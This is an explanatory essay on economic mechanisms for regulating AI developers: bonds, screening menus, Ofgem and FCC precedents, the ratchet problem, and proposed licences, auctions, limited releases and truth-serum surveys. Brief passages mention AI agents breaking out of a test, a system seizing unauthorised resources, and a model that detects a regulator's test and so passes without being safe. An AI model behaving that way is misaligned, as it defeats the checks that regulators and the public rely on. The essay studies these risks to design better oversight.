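Every kind of bond needs a rule for when the developer loses the money, and Reti and Weil describe three. Under the first, the developer loses it when a court finds the developer liable, which is accurate but slow. Under the second, a contract names an event that anyone can measure, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. This is fast, but the event may not match the harm. Under the third, developers lose the money when losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible. However, if five developers share such losses equally, each bears only a fifth of the cost of its own failures.

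According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), no market in AI catastrophe bonds has formed because there is no accepted measurable trigger. Withdrawals and outages are unreliable triggers, since a company may withdraw a model when nobody has suffered a loss, or cause large losses without an outage. After the attack on Hugging Face, the developer would have kept a bond tied to deaths, but would have lost on the same day a bond tied to agents breaking out of a test. However, Hugging Face detected the attack first, so even a simple trigger may depend on the victim noticing.

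Reti and Weil suggest, as one compromise, freezing the money when a measurable event occurs and paying it out only once a court confirms liability. An assurance bond could use the same two steps, which would keep a developer from spending or moving the money during a long lawsuit.

Costanza and Perrings would make the company prove that it did no harm, which would avoid many disputes. A factory beside a lake may be able to do this, but an AI developer could hardly prove that none of its millions of users got help with a crime, so under a strict version of the rule it would never get its deposit back. If the state has to prove the harm instead, diffuse damage will usually go unpunished. As a compromise, the state could be required to show that the harm occurred and that the model was probably involved. The developer would then have to produce its records or lose the deposit, so it would gain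 nothing by deleting its logs.

Whoever decides whether a breach occurred should also have no stake in the outcome. A treasury that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find a breach, so an independent panel or court should decide, and the money should go to victims or repairs.

### Small developers and very large harms

A fixed deposit is hardest on small companies. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but causes $100,000 on average because accidents are rare. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay $100,000 and would run the plant well.

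*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm a company could cause. A company with assets worth almost that much already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it prevents very little harm and gives up whatever good it would have done. Requiring insurance instead lets poorer companies take part, and can improve safety if insurers can see how careful the companies are. If insurers cannot see this, full insurance removes the reason to take care, and requiring companies to have assets of their own may work better.

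For AI, this suggests tying the deposit to what a model can do. A start-up with a small medical chatbot would deposit little, while a company of any size would deposit a lot before releasing a model that could help attack a power grid. Some capable start-ups would still have to stop or sell themselves to larger rivals. In Texas, the larger firms that took over most of the small firms' production were safer, but nobody knows whether that would be true in AI. A company's willingness to post a bond may also indicate how risky it believes its model to be.

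The largest harms exceed any possible deposit. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. A safeguard that lowered the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion to society, but a developer with $1.15 billion on deposit would pay no more than $1.15 million for it. The bond would give the developer a reason to pay for cheap precautions but not for most of the worthwhile ones. It would also provide no compensation for a disaster that killed everyone.

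The nuclear industry deals with this by sharing losses in layers. In the United States, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible beyond that. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think AI developers could form a similar mutual insurer, owned by its members. Each member would lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to demand access to the others' safety work. It would also know better than an investor what to look for. But the members are also competitors, and might prefer lenient standards for all of them to strict ones.

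Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. If a court found that an incident had carried a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the developer would owe $10 billion on top of damages for the actual harm. A deposit could guarantee part of that payment. But the court would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute, and developers would again gain by hiding near misses.

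## How a choice of contracts can reveal private information

A developer's willingness to post a bond depends partly on how risky it believes its models are, so a regulator can learn something from whether it agrees to post one. A government can seek such information deliberately by offering several contracts and letting each developer pick one. Economists call a set of contracts designed for this purpose a *screening menu*. Car insurers use one when they offer a cheaper policy that makes the driver pay the first £1,000 of any damage. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to choose that policy.

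*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) applied the idea to a monopoly that knows its costs better than its regulator does. The firm reports its costs, and the regulator uses the report to set the firm's price and subsidy, under a rule designed so that the firm has no reason to lie.

Such a menu must meet two conditions. Each developer must do at least as well with the contract meant for it as with any other on the menu, which economists call incentive compatibility. Each developer must also do at least as well with that contract as it would by not taking part.

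### Two developers with different costs

Suppose an auditor can verify a developer's safety level, q. Reaching level q costs one kind of developer ½q² and another kind q², and each unit of q is worth 4 to the public. The regulator knows that the two kinds are equally common but doesn't know which kind it is dealing with.

If the regulator knew which developer had low costs, it would ask that developer for level 4 and the high-cost developer for level 2, since beyond those levels another unit would cost more than it is worth. It would pay them 8 and 4, just enough to cover their costs. But if it offers both contracts to everyone, the low-cost developer will choose the one meant for the high-cost developer. Level 2 costs it only 2, so a payment of 4 leaves it a profit of 2, while level 4 leaves it nothing.

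The regulator could raise the payment for level 4 to 10. It does better by also making the other contract less tempting. If the high-cost developer's level is q, the regulator must pay it q². The low-cost developer could reach the same level for ½q², so the regulator must leave it a profit of ½q² to keep it from switching. With both kinds equally likely, the regulator chooses q to maximise

4q − q² − ½q²,

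which gives q = 1.33. The best menu is therefore level 4 for a payment of 8.89, or level 1.33 for 1.78.

| Contract | Low-cost developer's profit | High-cost developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 for 8.89 | 8.89 − 8 = 0.89 | 8.89 − 16 = −7.11 |
| Level 1.33 for 1.78 | 1.78 − 0.89 = 0.89 | 1.78 − 1.78 = 0 |

The high-cost developer chooses level 1.33 and breaks even. The low-cost developer earns the same from either contract, so paying a cent more for level 4 would make it choose that level. Its profit of 0.89 is an *information rent*, the extra amount the regulator must pay a developer that knows more than the regulator does.

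After payments, the public gains an average of 5.33 from this menu. It would gain 6 if the regulator knew each developer's costs, and at most 4 from any single contract offered to everyone.

The drawback is that the regulator chooses to buy less safety from the high-cost developer than would be worthwhile, a level of 1.33 instead of 2. If nine developers in ten had low costs, it would buy a level of only 0.36. This is a problem for safety policy because the high-cost developer may be the one whose models are hardest to make safe. A law could require at least level 2 from every developer, but if the regulator still covered the developers' costs, the information rent would rise to 2.

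This menu sorts developers by cost only if someone can verify q. If the auditor measures q badly, the developer that chooses level 4 may be the one that can look safe at the lowest cost.

A regulator also needs money to offer such a menu of contracts. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy for a regulator that cannot pay the firm. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a single minimum safety standard.

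### When the regulator can see what the work cost

A regulator may be able to audit a project's final cost without knowing whether a low figure came from luck, natural advantages or hard work. Laffont and Tirole analysed this combination of hidden information and hidden action in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), and again in a 1993 book. Their solution is to offer the firm a menu of cost-sharing contracts. In each contract, the firm's price is partly fixed in advance and partly based on its actual costs (Oxera, *In praise of the economics of regulation*, 2018).

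Suppose a safety project would cost one developer $60 million and another $100 million. The regulator offers either a fixed $80 million or full repayment of whatever the project costs. The first developer takes the fixed sum, makes $20 million, and keeps every further dollar it saves. The second chooses repayment and has no reason to cut costs. The regulator learns which developer has the higher costs, but loses the second developer's effort to reduce them. Contracts that repay part of any overrun ease this trade-off. In theory the ideal payment rule is a curve, but Evans (2010) notes that a regulator can usually replace it with a set of straight-line contracts, each touching the curve at one point.

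For AI, the weak point would again be the accounts, because a developer with a repayment contract could relabel other work as part of the safety project and charge the government for it.

### A menu that needs only outcomes

A government that can verify neither q nor costs can still offer a menu of contracts based on whether incidents occur. Suppose a developer can either accept full inspection or post a $1 billion bond, which it loses if a serious incident occurs. Posting the bond brings the developer a benefit of $30 million a year, including what it saves by avoiding inspection.

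A developer that knows its yearly risk of an incident is 1% expects the bond to cost it $10 million a year, so it gains $20 million by accepting. One that knows its risk is 5% expects the bond to cost it $50 million a year, so it chooses inspection. Developers gain from accepting the bond if their risk is below 3%, which is the benefit divided by the size of the bond.

The regulator learns this on the first day, whereas a decade without an incident would raise its estimate of the chance that it was dealing with the safer developer only from 50% to 60%. It can then send inspectors to the riskier developer. The menu also gives that developer a reason to improve. If it could cut its risk to 1% for less than $20 million a year, it would do so and post the bond.

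Tying up $1 billion would also cost the developer about $110 million a year at the rates used earlier, so the benefit would have to be worth $140 million a year to keep the dividing line at 3%.

A more serious problem is that developers choose based on their own estimates of their risk, which may be wrong. A developer that puts its risk at 1% when it is really 5% will post the bond, expecting to gain $20 million a year but actually losing $20 million on average. If developers with 1% and 5% risk are equally common, and half of the 5% group make this mistake, a third of the developers that post bonds and so avoid inspection are dangerous. Such mistakes could be common if, as Trout argues, the leading AI developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks.

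The sorting also fails when a developer does not care about losses beyond bankruptcy. Suppose its owners put up $400 million and borrow the rest of the deposit. After an incident, the company goes bankrupt and the lender loses the other $600 million. At a risk of 5%, the owners expect to lose only $20 million a year, so they accept the bond for the $30 million benefit. The dividing line moves from 3% to 7.5%. A lender that could recognise risky developers would charge them more, but lenders have the same trouble recognising them as the regulator does.

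The government could inspect a random sample of the developers that post bonds. This would catch some of those that are overconfident or nearly bankrupt, but it would also make the bond less attractive to the others.

### Britain's electricity networks

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, limits what regional electricity networks can charge because each is a monopoly. It sets each company's spending allowance partly from the company's own forecasts, so a company that forecasts too high may get a generous allowance and keep part of what it doesn't spend. In 2004 Ofgem introduced a menu, the Information Quality Incentive, to discourage such forecasts. The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, describes how the menu worked in the eight-year settlement that began in 2015.

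Ofgem made its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend, which the menu treated as 100. The company then submitted a forecast. A higher forecast raised its allowance by a quarter of the difference, but it lowered the share of any saving or overspend that fell to the company, from 65% at a forecast of 90 to 45% at 130. It also turned an upfront reward of 3.1 into a penalty of 3.9. The company's result was

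upfront payment + share × (allowance − actual spending).

For example, if Ofgem's estimate was £100 million, a company that forecast £120 million and spent £100 million got an allowance of £105 million. It kept half of the £5 million it saved and paid a penalty of £1.8 million, for a gain of £0.7 million. The table shows the result for other combinations of forecast and spending, in £ million per £100 million of Ofgem's estimate.

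| Company expects to spend | Forecasts 90 | Forecasts 100 | Forecasts 110 | Forecasts 120 | Forecasts 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **8.0** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |

In every row, the company earns the most by forecasting honestly. Without the upfront payment, a company that expected to spend 100 would have earned the most by giving the highest forecast, 130.

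Companies with high costs lost money even if they were honest. Ofgem could impose such losses more easily than an AI regulator could, because a network company cannot move its cables to another country.

The reward for honesty was also small. A company that expected to spend 100 but forecast 110 lost only 0.2. Ofgem based its own estimate partly on the companies' submissions, so a high forecast might raise that estimate. If the estimate rose by just 1%, the company would gain from exaggerating, ending up with about 2.1 instead of 1.7.

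One owner, with four of the 14 networks, bypassed the menu because Ofgem accepted its plan early. The other five owners submitted forecasts between 4% and 13% above Ofgem's final estimates. Three received upfront rewards of up to 1.1% of spending, and two paid penalties of 0.5%. The companies reported cutting their proposed spending by £743 million, or about 4%, after Ofgem declined to accept their first plans. They may have found real savings, but the cut suggests that the first forecasts were somewhat inflated.

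Ofgem also changed the terms after the companies had submitted their forecasts. It had announced that a company that forecast exactly 100, and then spent that amount, would earn only its normal return. Late adjustments to Ofgem's own estimates then left every remaining company above 100, so none would have received an upfront reward. Ofgem moved the break-even point to 102.9, which was worth about £290 million to the companies.

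British Gas, which supplies energy to households, appealed, arguing that the change could not improve forecasts already submitted and would teach companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop providing good information if it changed its estimates in a way that wiped out their rewards. The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that Ofgem was entitled to make some adjustment, and treated its size as a separate question. The authority pointed out that adding the same sum to every cell of the table leaves the honest forecast best in each row. However, an unexpected change can still affect whether companies trust the next menu.

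Ofgem later abandoned the menu. Its *Business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018) shows that it suspected companies were still forecasting more than they expected to spend. The menu's replacement, the Business Plan Incentive, rewards or penalises companies after a four-stage appraisal of their plans, according to Utility Week. Utility Week also reported that SP Energy Networks wanted Ofgem to improve the menu instead of abolishing it, while Northern Gas Networks called the new appraisal "highly subjective" and thought it would encourage cautious plans. Ofgem has kept the new scheme, which Oxera (2025) describes as part of the latest price controls.

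### American telephone companies

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used menus in the 1990s to regulate what local telephone companies charged long-distance companies for connecting calls. It capped these charges, and each year the cap rose by inflation minus a percentage for expected gains in productivity. Companies could keep more of their profits if they chose a higher percentage, which meant lower prices for customers. The D.C. Circuit's *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996) gives the terms of the first menu, and a survey of telephone regulation by the economist Sappington gives those of the second.

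| Period | Yearly reduction, before inflation | Return on investment kept in full | Return shared half and half with customers | Highest return a company could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–94 | 3.3% | Up to 12.25% | 12.25–16.25% | 14.25% |
| | 4.3% | Up to 13.25% | 13.25–17.25% | 15.25% |
| 1995–96 | 4.0% | Up to 12.25% | 12.25–14.25% | 13.25% |
| | 4.7% | Up to 12.25% | 12.25–20.25% | 16.25% |
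| | 5.3% | All | None | No limit |

Few companies chose 4.3% from the first menu, probably because each year on that option lowered a company's price cap by an extra 1% and let it keep at most one more percentage point of profit in return. Since nearly every company chose the same contract, the FCC learned less from their choices than from their profits. It had expected companies to reach the sharing range only rarely, but in 1993 most of them did, including all seven regional Bell companies. The FCC concluded that 3.3% had been too low.

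The second menu rewarded ambition much more. A company that chose 5.3% could keep everything it earned, but lost the protection against very low returns that the other options provided.

Sappington shows how a choice can help customers with an invented example. A regulator knows that a company could raise its yearly productivity growth by between 1 and 5 percentage points, with every value equally likely. If the regulator imposes a target the company can't meet, the company fails and customers keep only a quarter of their usual benefits. The best compulsory target is then 2.125 points. If the company may instead stay under the old rules, the regulator can safely raise the target to 2.5 points, and customers' average benefits are about 11% higher. For AI, a government could set a demanding standard for a voluntary fast track and keep ordinary inspection for developers that can't meet it.

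Sappington warns against letting companies switch contracts every year, because a company could shift its expenses into the years when its prices follow its costs and keep the savings in the years when they do not.

The FCC abandoned its menu in 1997. It had recognised that profit sharing encouraged each company to choose the percentage closest to its true productivity growth, but also weakened the incentive to become more productive (FCC 1995). It decided that the weaker incentive mattered more, ended sharing, and set a single figure of 6.5% for every company (FCC). Evidence from state regulation supports that judgement. In one study that Sappington reviews, price caps doubled the installation of fibre-optic cable compared with traditional regulation, but caps combined with profit sharing produced almost no increase.

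But without a menu, the FCC had to defend one number for companies with very different prospects. In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit upheld the end of profit sharing but found that the FCC had not properly justified the 6.5%, and told it to explain the figure.

### The ratchet problem

A company that chooses a demanding contract reveals that its costs are low, and the regulator can use this information to set tougher terms in the next contract. Knowing this, the company may hide its low costs from the start. Economists call this the *ratchet problem*, and Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their theory to cover it.

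Suppose the regulator uses the menu for low-cost and high-cost developers for one year and then writes new contracts. If a developer chose level 4, the regulator knows its costs are low and will pay it only 8, which leaves no profit. If the developer chose level 1.33, the regulator assumes its costs are high and offers 4 for level 2, which would give a low-cost developer a profit of 2. A low-cost developer can therefore gain 2 in the second year by hiding its costs in the first, so the regulator has to raise the first-year payment for level 4 from 8.89 to 10.89 to get it to choose that level. The low-cost developer's information rent over the two years is then 2.89, compared with 1.78 if the regulator could commit to repeating the original menu.

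Longer relationships make this worse. If four more years follow the first, hiding is worth 8, and the first payment has to be 16.89, which is more than the 16 it costs a high-cost developer to reach level 4. The high-cost developer will then also choose level 4, take the money for one year and leave, so the menu no longer separates the two types of developer.

Regulators do tighten their terms. Oxera's *RIIO-2 Draft Determinations* (2020) shows that Ofgem's cost benchmark for gas networks became more demanding from one price review to the next. In the United States, the high profits of the early 1990s led the FCC to raise its minimum percentage from 3.3% to 4.0%. For each year a company had chosen 3.3%, the FCC also lowered its price cap by 0.7%. Companies that had chosen 4.3% escaped this cut, so in that respect the FCC punished companies for hiding their potential rather than for revealing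 it.

When the FCC revised its percentage again in 1997, it adjusted the caps for only one past year, because it worried that companies would come to see its policies as changeable. The court agreed that price caps work only if companies believe "that their efficiencies will not come back to haunt them". Sappington found that incentive schemes generally had modest effects on telephone companies, and suggested the ratchet as one possible reason.

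The usual remedy is to fix the terms for a long time, as Ofgem did for eight years. An AI regulator that did the same would end up enforcing safety levels written for models no longer in use. It could instead commit to a rule for updating the terms, such as tying them to the industry's average cost. With 14 networks, each company's costs make up about 7% of that average, but with five AI developers the share is 20%, so each developer would still have some reason to hide low costs. Basing each developer's terms only on its rivals' costs would remove that reason, provided the developers did not agree to hide their low costs together.

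## Menus, auctions and truth-telling payments proposed for AI

Four designs from 2024 to 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI developers, using licences, an auction, a limited release and a survey.

### Licences that depend on test results

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can test a company's AI service from outside but cannot see inside the model or how the company trained it. The company pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence limits how much the company may earn, up to a fixed cap, based on how the service performs on the regulator's test. Ideally, every compliant company can find a licence worth more to it than the fee, while non-compliant companies cannot and so stay out.

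In one version, the licence works like a series of bets. Suppose the law requires a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests, and the company pays a $10 million fee for a licence that starts out worth the same amount. The company chooses how much of the licence's value to stake on each test request. For example, it could choose a stake at which each refusal raises the value by 5% and each failure to refuse cuts it by 45%.

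| Refusals in 100 requests | Final value of the licence |
|---|---|
| 95 | $52 million |
| 90 | $2 million |
| 80 | About $3,000 |

A company whose model refuses exactly 90% of requests in the long run will usually lose money and occasionally make a lot, but on average its licence is worth no more than the fee. A company that knows its model refuses 95% can expect to profit.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can keep out all non-compliant companies and admit all compliant ones only if every mixture of non-compliant behaviours is also non-compliant. Suppose a company has two non-compliant models and sends each request to one of them at random. The expected value of any licence for this mixed service is the average of its values for the two models. If no licence is worth the fee for either model, none is worth the fee for the mixture. So if the law counts the mixture as compliant, the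 regulator must either exclude a compliant service or admit a non-compliant model.

Checklists usually have this problem. Suppose the law requires a service to refuse more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and more than 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Service | Biology refusals | Cyberattack refusals | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 100% | No |
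| A or B at random | 85% | 85% | Yes |

A menu that excludes the first two services must also exclude the third. It must also exclude another company whose single model refuses 85% of both kinds of request, because that model's test evidence looks the same as the third service's. The problem arises because compliance is a checklist. Failing one item makes a service non-compliant, but two services that fail different items may pass both when mixed. A rating that requires a minimum score in each subject is also a checklist of this kind.

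Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. The regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but in the example a service would then need refusal rates totalling more than 180%, so one with 85% on each would have to stay out. Alternatively, the regulator can set a standard for a weighted average of the scores. A perfect menu then exists, but requiring an average above 80% would admit both A and B.

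Their experiments illustrate the theorem on simple cases. In one, a provider switched at random among three forbidden patterns of behaviour. A regulator granted it a licence after comparing the results with each pattern separately, but not after also considering mixtures of the patterns. In another, two image classifiers learned to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared against water. The classifier trained in the ordinary way often relied on the background, and its licence never repaid the fee of 15. The other was trained to depend less on the background, and its licence rose to the cap of 250. A simulated fairness rule kept out unfair providers but could also discourage some borderline ones, because the regulator's measure of unfairness was biased.

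The weakest assumption is that the service behaves the same way in the test as it does with customers. A model that detects the test could earn a valuable licence without being safe. Companies must also know how compliant they are. The menu itself bars nobody, so an overconfident company will pay the fee and enter the market.

### An auction for safer models

Companies could also compete for a reward, as *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes. The regulator sets a minimum safety level and announces a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits a model. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and clears the rest for release. It then pairs the cleared models at random and gives the bonus to the safer one in each pair. Economists call this an all-pay auction,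 because the losers cannot recover what they spent.

With only a minimum standard, a developer spends just enough to meet it. The bonus gives it a reason to spend more. Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the bonus to a developer, and F(v) the share of participating developers that value the bonus at less than v. If every developer responds as well as it can to the others, each spends

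p + v·F(v) − (the area under F from 0 to v).

Suppose reaching the minimum costs $100 million, and developers' values for the bonus are spread evenly between zero and $100 million. A developer that values the bonus at v million dollars then spends 100 + v²/200, in millions of dollars.

| Value of the bonus to the developer | Spending on safety | Chance of winning | Average gain from competing for the bonus |
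|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $102 million | 20% | $2 million |
| $60 million | $118 million | 60% | $18 million |
| $100 million | $150 million | 100% | $50 million |

A developer that values the bonus at $60 million could raise its chance of winning to 80% by spending $132 million, but its average gain would fall to $16 million.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. Both figures come from calculations with assumed distributions of developers' values, and no real company took part. The auction hardly changes participation when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive to reach. The comparison favours the auction because developers get no bonus under the minimum standard alone. A flat subsidy for every model that passed would also attract more participants, though it would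 give them no reason to exceed the minimum.

The design assumes that a model becomes safer as its developer spends more on safety. To support this, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on faces and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. A measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence that a fairer classifier requires more data, which costs money, but it does not show that a larger safety budget makes a model safer.

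The weakest assumption is that the regulator can tell which of two models is safer. Bornstein and colleagues leave the method of checking this to future work, but suggest that developers give the regulator access to their models and face audits and legal action if they cheat. They cite the Future of Life Institute's index as evidence that a regulator could score models comprehensively. But that index gives substantial credit for documents and public statements, so a developer might win the bonus by publishing more.

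The small number of leading developers creates further problems. With six of them, the second safest has a one in five chance of being drawn against the safest and losing the bonus. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and dividing the bonus according to wins, which would give the second safest about four fifths of it. This would reduce the role of luck, but the six companies could still agree not to exceed the minimum.

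### Limited release before approval

A developer may sincerely believe that its AI system is safer than the regulator thinks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this disagreement. In its model, the developer chooses a price and how many people may use the system, first in a short early period and then in the long run. Releasing the system early to a limited number of users may reveal how harmful it is. The regulator sees the results but doesn't know how optimistic the developer was beforehand.

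A tax on realised harm fails to deter an optimistic developer, who expects to pay little. Suppose a release would bring $100 million in benefits and might cause $10 billion of harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 2%, for an expected loss of $200 million. The developer puts the chance at 0.5%, so it expects to pay $50 million in tax and goes ahead with the release.

A tax on expected harm, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop that release. It works less well for setting the size of a trial. An optimistic developer thinks the trial will probably lead to a profitable full release, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants a larger one. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users in the trial. If the developer values the future release twice as highly as the regulator does, and the tax has corrected every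 other difference between them, the developer will want four times as many users as the regulator.

The regulator could correct this by taxing optimists more heavily, but every developer would then claim to be a pessimist. A single tax rate has to suit developers with different beliefs, so it generally produces trials of the wrong size.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it caps the number of early users based on its own estimate of the risk. After seeing the results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This policy gives the best outcome in the model, judged by the regulator's beliefs. Developers in the model are never more pessimistic than the regulator, so they all release to as many users as the cap allows, whatever their private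 beliefs. A subsidy could achieve the same result if it were large enough and the government paid it only to developers that chose the right trial size.

The policy does not sort developers as a screening menu does. Its purpose is to produce information that neither side had before.

The result depends on the model's setup. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own. Mandatory testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers had limited liability. In the 2026 version, approval based on a trial still works under limited liability, but a tax on realised harm does not.

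The assumption most likely to fail is that the regulator can reverse a release. A developer that lets people download its model cannot take back the copies. If release is irreversible, the proposed policy reduces to allowing or forbidding it at the start. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be true of political polarisation, one of their examples, but a single malicious user could be enough for a biological attack. A short trial is also unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophe, just as a decade without an accident is weak evidence that a developer took care.

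### Paying for honest estimates of risk

A regulator can also ask people what they think the risk is, but it has to give them a reason to answer honestly. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, in return for cover against disasters too large for private insurers. The government would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and regularly survey experts, including the developers, to estimate how likely each kind is.

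The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who answered well. Each respondent gives an opinion and predicts how others will answer. The method pays more for answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a certain risk is high or low. People often treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Respondents who privately think the risk is high might expect 50% of people to say "high", while those who think it is low expect only 20% to say so. Each group then expects its own honest answer to be surprisingly common:

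| Private opinion | Share this person expects to say "high" | Average prediction this person expects | Answer this person expects to be surprisingly common |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 35% | "High" |
| Low | 20% | 26% | "Low" |

In the first row, half of the respondents predict 50% and the other half 20%, which averages 35%. In the second row, a fifth predict 50% and the rest 20%, which averages 26%. A person who thinks the risk is low therefore expects 80% of people to answer "low" but the average prediction for "low" to be only 74%, so answering "low" should pay best.

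This works if respondents have no other motive and believe that most others will be honest. But developers have another motive, because lower estimates mean lower fees. The danger is greatest when there are few respondents. For example, four developers might agree to say "low" when everyone privately thinks the risk is high and predicts that 10% will say "low".

| Respondents | Share who say "low" | Average prediction for "low" | Do the four earn the bonus? |
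|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 100 | 4% | 10% | No |

In a group of ten respondents, the developers earn both a bonus and a lower fee by lying. Trout therefore wants independent experts to form a large majority of respondents. The government would also fine collusion, reward people who exposed it, and forbid participants from surveying experts privately just beforehand. Enough independent experts may be hard to find, because people who work for the developers hold much of the relevant knowledge.

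Another proposed safeguard is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Understating the risk then lowers only its rivals' fees, so the developer gains nothing from it unless its rivals do the same. But a developer that wants its rivals to pay more now has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

Even if respondents answer honestly, the fee may not reward an individual developer's safety effort. The proposal recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, and its sample question asks how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount. Two developers that used the same amount would then pay about the same fee, even if only one took care. Trout found a similar flaw in the fees for nuclear plants. The government could ask about each developer separately, but fewer respondents would know enough to answer.

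The fees could also fund safety research. Under quadratic financing, developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million in total, including $20 million of public money. If one developer gave the whole $5 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, but it also gives a company a reason to pay others to contribute in their own names.

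### How much hidden effort each design can tolerate

None of the four designs requires the regulator to watch researchers at work, but they differ in how they affect effort the regulator cannot see. For example, the team of eight could either search thoroughly for deception or stop after the first hundred situations.

| Design | When a thorough search would pay |
|---|---|
| Licences | If the regulator's test can detect the deception that the team removed |
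| Auction | If the regulator's score for the model rises by enough to beat a rival |
| Limited release | If the deception would have shown up in the trial and prevented approval |
| Survey | If respondents hear about the work and the fee depends on it |

The auction handles hidden effort worst. A developer that spends money on work the score does not measure has less left to compete on work the score does measure, so the auction may make the multitask problem worse. The licences have a similar weakness, but companies do not have to outdo one another. Limited release can catch dangers that nobody thought to test for, if they appear early. However, developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model do not choose how much safety work to do, so the model's main result does not show that limited release would encourage any.

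In principle, the survey depends least on what regulators can observe, because researchers could be among the respondents and report what no test shows. That advantage disappears if the researchers fear for their jobs or if the fee depends only on computing power.

Limited release is also the proposal closest to existing practice. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which companies try out products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected users in a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the testing in their model. Anthropic made that decision itself, whereas under the policy they propose, the regulator would set the size of the trial and decide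 what happened next.

The evidence for the licences and the auction comes from proofs and computer experiments. Trout says that existing studies of the truth serum agree with the theory but that more tests are needed. A government could cheaply test whether experts took the survey seriously by running it for a few years before charging any fees. This trial would provide less evidence about whether developers would stay honest once their answers cost them money.
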